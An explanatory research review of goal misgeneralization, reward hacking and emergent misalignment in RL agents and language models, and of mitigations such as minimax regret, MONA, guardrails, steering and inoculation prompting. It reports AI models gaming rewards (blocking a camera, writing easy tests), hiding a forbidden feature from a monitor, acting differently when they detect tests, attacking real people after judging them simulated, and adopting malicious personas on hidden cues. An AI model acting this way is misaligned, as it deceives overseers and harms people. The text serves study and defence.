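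Language models can now choose experiments themselves. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (2025) describes an agent that tried several formulas for a hidden force, tested the best one in further experiments and ended with a law that explained 99.99% of the variation. Such an agent can draw on the physics in its training data, so it did not find the mechanism entirely without being told.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, invented 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws so that recall would be less useful. Agents built on eleven language models could place particles in each world and watch them move, then had to submit an explanation of the law and a program that predicted the motion. The strongest agents passed about half of the worlds, and consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden, such as invisible particles. The model with the most accurate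 predictions did not give the best explanations.

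## Can the approach carry over to an agent's goals?

Models that forecast rivers or orbits only make predictions, while an AI agent also acts. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and those that earn more reward become more likely. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent learns to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training.

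### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In one, agents played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

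An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the training and found that its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random positions. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A developer who saw only the 59.13% figure might have concluded that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

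Learning the wrong goal is much like learning a shortcut. In training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every level, just as shape and position gave the same answers for the stars and moons. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on the inductive bias of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one when the proxy depends on simpler features, or when the agent makes progress on it more often.

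They also tested which proxy the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

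### What predicts the goal an agent learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question with 108 agents in simple mazes. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second kind. Afterwards, they tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects by placing each pair in a maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

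The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two such objects in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. A feature that appeared in both stages became more valuable, and new features gained less value as a result.

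A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and each stage of training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until the goal's value reaches 4. The table shows these values for an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then red rings.

| | After red crosses | After red rings |
|---|---|---|
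| Value of red | 2 | 3 |
| Value of the cross shape | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the ring shape | 0 | 1 |
| Value of a red ring | 2 | 4 |

The red ring already has a value of 2 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 1 to the value of each of its features. The agent still values crosses more than rings. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another are e raised to the difference in their values, so this agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 73% of the time, even though its most recent goal was a ring.

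The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that left out the order of the stages predicted nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent has had.

Such predictions may not transfer to other agents. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. In one of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

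### The case against the analogy

A sceptic can accept that a proxy goal resembles a shortcut and still doubt that building in a known mechanism would prevent it. Nobody has an equation for acting as the developers intend, as hydrologists have for the conservation of water. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that it is apparently impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They compare the problem to drafting laws, which people can obey to the letter while defeating their purpose.

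Developers also can't measure an agent's goal. Hydrologists can compare a predicted flow with a gauge reading, and the modeller of a PINN can check the residual at any new point. Developers have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition depends on whether an agent's behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. To apply this definition, a developer has to say in advance how plausible each possible goal is. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally hard and that the computation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The disagreement between the CoinRun agent and its critic also raises doubt about whether an agent has a single goal.

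An AI model may notice that it is being tested, whereas measuring a river doesn't change how it flows. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would score as well as one that always behaves well, so signs of a test can become a shortcut.

A model can notice a test without changing what it does. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the audit results could be too favourable by an unknown amount.

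Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Developers can use monitoring to stop an agent before it causes harm. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports signs that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

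These objections count heavily against any plan to write down an agent's whole goal, but preventing a shortcut can take much less knowledge. In the drug example, it was enough to know that the ward has no effect on the drug. The developers of a CoinRun agent likewise know that the coin's position should not matter, even if they can't define a coin in pixels.

### Varying the training environments

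The simplest way to use this knowledge is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. Like the methods that look for causal relations across hospitals, moving the coin works by breaking the link between the proxy and the intended goal.

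In a more complex environment, developers may not know which links to break, and the situations that would break them may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training objective designed to find these situations. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its regret in a situation is the best expected reward any policy could earn there minus the expected reward its own policy earns. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, while minimax expected regret training minimises the largest expected regret an adversary could produce by choosing the situations.

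Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |

Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it gets within 0.02 of the best average reward, it may well produce a mouse that goes to the corner. Under minimax regret, the same margin rules this policy out, because its regret is 1 whenever the adversary moves the cheese.

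Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent can see the whole situation, an ideal policy does as well as possible in each one, so its largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and therefore in any mixture of situations it meets later. If training uses average reward instead, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can be within ε of the best whenever the revealing situations make up at most a share ε of training.

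An adversary that only minimized reward would be less useful, because it could choose mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns zero reward in such a maze, so the mouse has nothing to learn. The regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions of the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. The two regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them more often. The more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels.

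In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training taught the mouse the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the dish task, 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1% in the corner task. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL performed well in all three tasks with as few as one level in 100,000 separating the goals.

The results were worse when the software had to estimate the best possible reward, as it usually must in practice. Its estimate was the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level. If a level has three chests and the agent has always opened exactly one, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is two chests. In the chest task, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did.

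The method also needs a source of revealing situations. When the training levels included none, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese. A maze generator can easily do this, but the developers of a medical model can't generate patients from another hospital. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is right in the unusual situations the adversary finds, where a sceptic would expect a written goal to go wrong. Their guarantee covers only situations the adversary can produce. If the agent can tell real situations from simulated ones, it could learn to behave well only in the simulations.

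### Restricting the paths to reward

Sometimes the reward is flawed. A system that recommends articles may get clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, although its developers only wanted it to serve the tastes users already had. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. In goal misgeneralization, the agent earns less reward when it fails, as the CoinRun agent did. Developers may be able to counter reward hacking by using causal knowledge to block some of the paths through which an action can lead to reward.

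Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to what they call delicate state. These are parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, for which a good reward is hard to write and which an agent could easily manipulate. The agent learns to maximise the effect of its actions on reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate state. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

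U(a, Z₀) instead of U(a, Z_a),

where U is the total reward, Z_a is the delicate state that would follow from action a, and Z₀ is the state that would follow from some default action.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

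| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward with the person assumed to stay on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person aside and take the short path | 10 | 0 |

The agent trained on the second column takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it can still respond to the delicate state without having a reason to change it. The designers only need to know that the person's position is not a legitimate means to the ice cream, and don't need to decide how bad it is to push someone into a river.

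The researchers also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system, where it reduced the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Preferences still changed, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulation assumed that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to manipulate therefore makes an agent safe only if its side effects are harmless.

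The designers must also know the causal paths. *Agent Incentives* (2021) notes that this requirement applies to causal models in general, although designers know some of the paths because they chose the agent's objective. Knowing the causal diagram isn't enough to calculate effects over several steps. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments alone can't determine these effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

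### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block a different set of paths, those that run through the agent's own later rewards. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step i with all the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

MONA credits it only with

rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about that action.

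In one test, an agent pushes boxes into a hole for a reward of 1 each and loses 0.01 per step. The game ends when a camera detects the first box going in, as the designers intend. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. If this takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.2 but gains 1, so ordinary training reinforces cheating. Under MONA, the reward for the second box does not count towards the credit for blocking the camera. The agent learned to cheat under ordinary training but not under MONA.

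A test with loan applications is closer to shortcut learning. The researchers generated applications in which the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A language model rewrote each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone.

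With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as high as possible without using nationality. The monitor made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid them.

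In a third task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The model learned to signal nationality again, because its rewritten text could now be rewarded for its effect on the later decision. The approval therefore has to be based on a prediction of what will help rather than on the observed outcome.

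Replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one may be difficult. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network version of the camera task. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then ran small experiments in which a trained classifier supplied the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The agent may have learned too little to cheat or to do the task as intended, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

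MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It may keep an agent from finding good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a mistake to top players. The researchers developed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, in which they saw no need for it.

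Path-specific objectives and MONA change what training rewards, but this does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. In CoinRun, the reward was already correct, but the agent still learned to run to the end of the level.

### Separating a model of the world from any goal

Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by building a system without goals. Their proposed Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training rewards accurate probabilities instead of results in the world.

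Such a system could help scientists and also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is above a set limit.

It is sensible to keep several theories when the data don't distinguish between them. In the earlier example of two epidemics with the same early growth, cutting transmission by 65% stops one but not the other. A system that modeled only the wrong epidemic could recommend the cut with high confidence. A system that assigned both equal probability would report a 50% chance that the epidemic keeps growing despite the cut. This protection works only if the system's theories include the true one, or one close to it.

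One objection to the proposal is that a goal could emerge anyway. For example, a system that forecasts elections could make its forecasts more accurate by influencing voters. To address this, Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world. They would also have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

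The system could also learn shortcuts about the world. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity, and most of Zou and colleagues' glucose models predicted well but ranked interventions no better than chance. A guardrail has to judge interventions, often ones that nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training objective. That would reduce errors from incomplete training, but it wouldn't help distinguish between theories that fit the data equally well.

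The sceptic's point about writing down a goal also applies to the guardrail, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. This is easier than specifying everything an agent should do, since the guardrail only has to evaluate one proposed action at a time.

A guardrail also leaves the agent's goal unchanged, and the agent may propose many actions. Suppose the guardrail approves one in every 1,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes 1,000 different harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that learned which kinds of harm the guardrail underestimates would need far fewer attempts.

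## Can training keep shortcuts out of a language model's goals?

Developers can't write down everything an assistant should do, but they often know some features of an answer that should not matter. For example, an answer should not earn a higher reward just for being long. Several methods use this knowledge, either in the reward model that scores a language model's answers or in the fine-tuning that changes its behaviour.

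### What a reward model learns to favour

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another AI model has marked the better one. It gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a model scores each answer as a × accuracy + b × length, and the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The preferred answer then scores a + b higher, so a model with a = 3 and b = 0 and one with a = 0 and b = 3 fit the data equally well. Both give the preferred answer a 95% chance of being chosen. But if a short, accurate answer competes with a long, inaccurate one, the first model gives the accurate answer a 95% chance and the second gives it 5%.

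Real reward models have this problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward scores correlate strongly with answer length, and that language models tend to write longer answers after reinforcement learning. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) found that a standard reward model's scores also correlated with tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user).

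### Penalising named features

Ye and colleagues treat all of these as shortcuts and try to remove them together. Their method, PRISM, measures a list of features in each answer. Simple rules measure its length and the variety of its words, and the language model GPT-4o scores qualities such as sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. Training then minimises

L = −mean log σ(r₁ − r₂ − λ₁K) + λ₂R,

where answer 1 is the preferred one. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. The reward model therefore needs a larger lead on pairs that the shortcuts can't rank, which gives those pairs more weight. The effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 and so raises a pair's weight by no more than 11%. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature, so it penalises a score that rises or falls with length.

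A score can depend on length even when its correlation with length is zero. If answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 characters get scores of 2, 3, 3 and 2, the correlation is zero even if length alone determines the score. The penalty can also penalize a good score. In the accuracy example, the better answer was always longer, so a score based only on accuracy would also correlate with length. The distance correlation penalty for X-rays had the same problem. PRISM's list even includes helpfulness, which a reward model is presumably meant to reward.

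PRISM improved accuracy on tests that differed from its training data. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, it chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the best rival and 84.7% for a standard reward model from the project that collected PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench, which contains misleading differences in style, PRISM averaged 71.0%, and the next best model averaged 70.1%. The scores PRISM gave to answers on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

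However, PRISM scored only 46.9% on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, which is worse than guessing, while another model scored 53.0%. Removing the measured correlations was evidently not enough. The other models on this benchmark were also trained on different data, so a lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence about the method itself.

Ye and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models and to pick the best of eight answers. They report that PRISM led to more wins against GPT-4 than three other reward models did, with answers of moderate length. These tests matter because a reward model can do well on fixed pairs of answers and still fail once a language model searches for answers the reward model overrates.

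### Pairs that differ in one respect

Causal reward models are meant to break the link between a shortcut and the label, ideally with counterfactual pairs. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as a times its accuracy plus b times its length, and developers add pairs of answers that differ only in length, labeled as equally good. The scores in each pair differ by b times the difference in length, so training them to be equal pushes b to zero. Pairs that differ only in accuracy would raise a.

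*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two kinds of method. RRM adds examples that counter the shortcut, while CROME creates examples by changing the attributes that should determine the reward.

Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to make. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that cutting an answer from length 100 to length 50 usually changes its content. The paper instead requires part of the model to be statistically independent of length. This condition is weaker, since a model can satisfy it and still change its score when only the length changes.

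*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's features into causal and non-causal parts. On math problems, the model's average score had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across answers of different lengths, and the model was much less sensitive to length than strong alternatives. These problems resembled the training data, so the result does not show how the model would respond to a new kind of shortcut.

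Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee the intended goal, as the CoinRun agents showed.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change far more than developers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

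The training examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be malicious", much as the stars and moons fit a rule based on shape and one based on position. The examples need not be harmful. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, caused emergent misalignment.

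Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of performance on the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially appeared to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this result depended largely on response length.

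Early stopping is a useful baseline because it requires no knowledge of the unwanted trait. Four other methods do require some.

| Method | What developers must supply | What happens during training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Internal directions that represent the trait | The software removes them |
| Gradient routing | Labels for at least some of the bad examples | Those examples change only a chosen part of the network |
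| Preventative steering | Prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite | The software adds the trait to the network's activity |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait | The prompt asks for it |

### Removing a concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, works on activations, the internal numbers that a network computes for each piece of text. It has four steps:

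1. Developers fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations change.
2. They find the main directions of change, or break the activations down into simpler features.
3. A person or another model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks those that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Developers fine-tune the original model again, this time removing the chosen directions as it learns.

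If h is a list of activations and the columns of Q are the chosen directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other, the last step replaces h with

h − QQᵀh.

Removing the direction (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Training can't use the removed direction to fit the data, and the model runs normally after training.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each training set demonstrated a desired trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous advice on extreme sports. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between learning the desired trait and avoiding the unwanted one than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. Riché and colleagues used a different way of finding the directions to ablate than the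 original method did, so their results may understate how well the original works.

### Sending bad examples to one part of the network

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which weights each training example can change, without altering the activations. Suppose a network has parts A and B. Ordinary examples update both, but examples labelled as bad update only A. After training, the developers delete A, which ideally removes the bad behaviour.

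Cloud and colleagues report that this works even when only a limited part of the data is labelled. This is probably because, once A produces the behaviour, unlabelled examples of it cause little error and so hardly change B. The same effect kept LaBonte and Muthukumar's network from learning the intended rule. The remaining two methods use this effect deliberately, supplying the unwanted trait from outside the weights so that training does less to build it into them.

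### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find a persona vector, developers run the model with prompts that bring out a trait and with prompts that suppress it. The vector is the average difference in the model's activations between the two sets of runs. Developers add a multiple of this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

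In a simplified version, suppose the training data shows the trait at strength 5, and the model shows it at strength w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from the steering. Training makes w + s equal 5. Without steering, w becomes 5 and the trait stays in the model. With s = 5, w stays at 0 and the trait disappears when the steering stops. With s = 3, w becomes 2, so the model still has the trait at strength 2 after the steering stops.

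*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three models. Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) raised the trait score to 89–100%. The table gives the trait score with the strongest steering tested, and the share of attempts to get harmful answers that succeeded with and without steering.

| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
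|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering reduced ability little, if at all, as scores on a broad knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering grew stronger. But most of the trait usually remained, and steering against hallucination changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. The change in refusals was welcome here, but steering also had unwelcome side effects. For example, on a different safety test, steering against sycophancy raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

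### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to behave badly only when asked.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on an ordinary shortcut. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link. The researchers tried adding an instruction to the training prompt to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience. The best wording of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

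In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed a given test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model still wrote correct programs more often than before training.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used one general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", when training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes. This greatly reduced broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and did not do significantly worse on tests of instruction-following and alignment than models trained without the instruction.

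Other results show some costs. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish text in capital letters and inoculated against Spanish, the model also learned to use capitals less reliably. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation did not significantly harm performance on the main task when the training data contained no bad behaviour, although in one setting the model became worse at following instructions. The prompt's wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

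Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models. Riché and colleagues cite its 2025 report that the method cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%. The models still learned to hack the reward, but this led to less misalignment in their other behaviour. Kohonen argues that developers should not use inoculation against reward hacking itself.

### Behaviour that returns with a cue

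A model that has learned to behave badly only when asked may also do so in response to other cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to say it is Hitler when a question asks for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models did so 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one model, and seven of the other nine said they were Hitler in at most 1% of their answers when given no special instruction.

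Restoring the training instruction brought the persona back at a rate close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked better, since the persona returned only with instructions very similar to that prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found similar problems with ordinary remedies. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. Adding an instruction to format answers as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. The standard questions did not reveal this misalignment because they contained none of the cues that triggered it.

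Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this, since the model learns from its own answers. To imitate that, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The original inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer produced any. But the benefit varied by model and was small for Qwen3-32B.

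Developers can also show the model what to do when nobody asks for the bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of the training examples that were free of the unwanted trait. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of training, gave them varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated the rest. Across six experiments, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the desired trait than standard inoculation. The method depends on sorting the examples correctly, since bad examples among the supposedly clean ones brought much of the unwanted trait back.

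Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train the adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attach it during the main training and then discard it. Users can't type an adapter into a prompt, so it should leave fewer triggers. The simplest version produced no new triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompts had produced several. It suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but preserved less of the desired one than inoculation prompting did.

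### Does the content matter?

Researchers have tested several of these methods with the wrong mechanism, and usually found that the mechanism's content mattered. In the restaurant experiment, naming the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse than naming ambience. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful prompt but did not mention the errors in the code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

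Riché and colleagues ran a test closer to ablating random directions, replacing the trained adapter with random weights of the same overall size. The results were about the same as with no adapter. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait somewhat, but significantly less than the adapter trained on that trait did.

The partial success of the unrelated adapter fits a warning in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026). Any fixed instruction that appears only in training can make a model tie what it learns to that instruction. The unwanted trait then fades in normal use, when the instruction is absent, but the desired one may fade too. Studies that don't test an irrelevant prompt for comparison can therefore overstate how much of the effect comes from the inoculation prompt's content.

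*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested concept removal by fine-tuning a medical language model to predict deaths while blocking some of its internal features. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved its predictions. The improvement did not come simply from having fewer features, because blocking the same number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse.

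These results are better than those for biological pathways, perhaps because an inoculation prompt or adapter directly concerns the behaviour developers want to prevent, as the expert orderings did in the blood glucose experiments.

### A list of wrong answers

Most of these methods need developers to identify what the model should not learn. A physical law can exclude errors that nobody thought of, because it holds for every right answer. Water balance, for example, rules out any prediction that creates water, whatever cue produced it. By contrast, PRISM penalises only the features on its list, which does not include headings or bullet points, for instance.

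In the drug example, deleting the ward blocks one shortcut, while letting k depend only on kidney function blocks every irrelevant input. For a language model, the equivalent would be a complete list of what makes an answer good, which developers can't write. CROME comes closest because it strengthens the influence of attributes that should matter, but someone still has to choose those attributes.

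The same instruction about a malicious assistant worked for three quite different datasets, perhaps because the unwanted generalisations all involved malice. It did much less when Tan and colleagues made the bad behaviour depend on a secret trigger. The prompt then had to mention an unusual token in the user's message, but not which one. Mallen notes that specific prompts work best in ordinary fine-tuning but require developers to know how a model will misbehave, while general prompts have worked in reinforcement learning.

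### Could a model learn to evade the measure?

Training against a measure can teach a model to score well on it without changing in the way developers want. In the MONA loan experiment, for example, the model hid nationality in its tone. An internal measure could fail in the same way. Suppose developers remove the direction (1, 0), but the network can also represent the trait along (0.6, 0.8). Removal leaves (0, 0.8), so most of the signal remains, and the model will learn to use it if it helps fit the data.

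One reply is that steering and inoculation impose no penalty that a model could evade by hiding the trait. They supply the trait during training, so there is little pressure on the weights to learn it, whether hidden or open. This is an advantage over a penalty like PRISM's, but Dubiński and colleagues' experiments show that a trait can remain and appear when a cue is present, even when nothing in training rewarded hiding it.

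Developers can also keep some measures out of training and use them only for testing. Riché and colleagues had another AI model search through conversations for prompts that would bring out harmful behaviour. The prompts it found did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence because the search covered only 20 conversations per model and could easily have missed a rare trigger.
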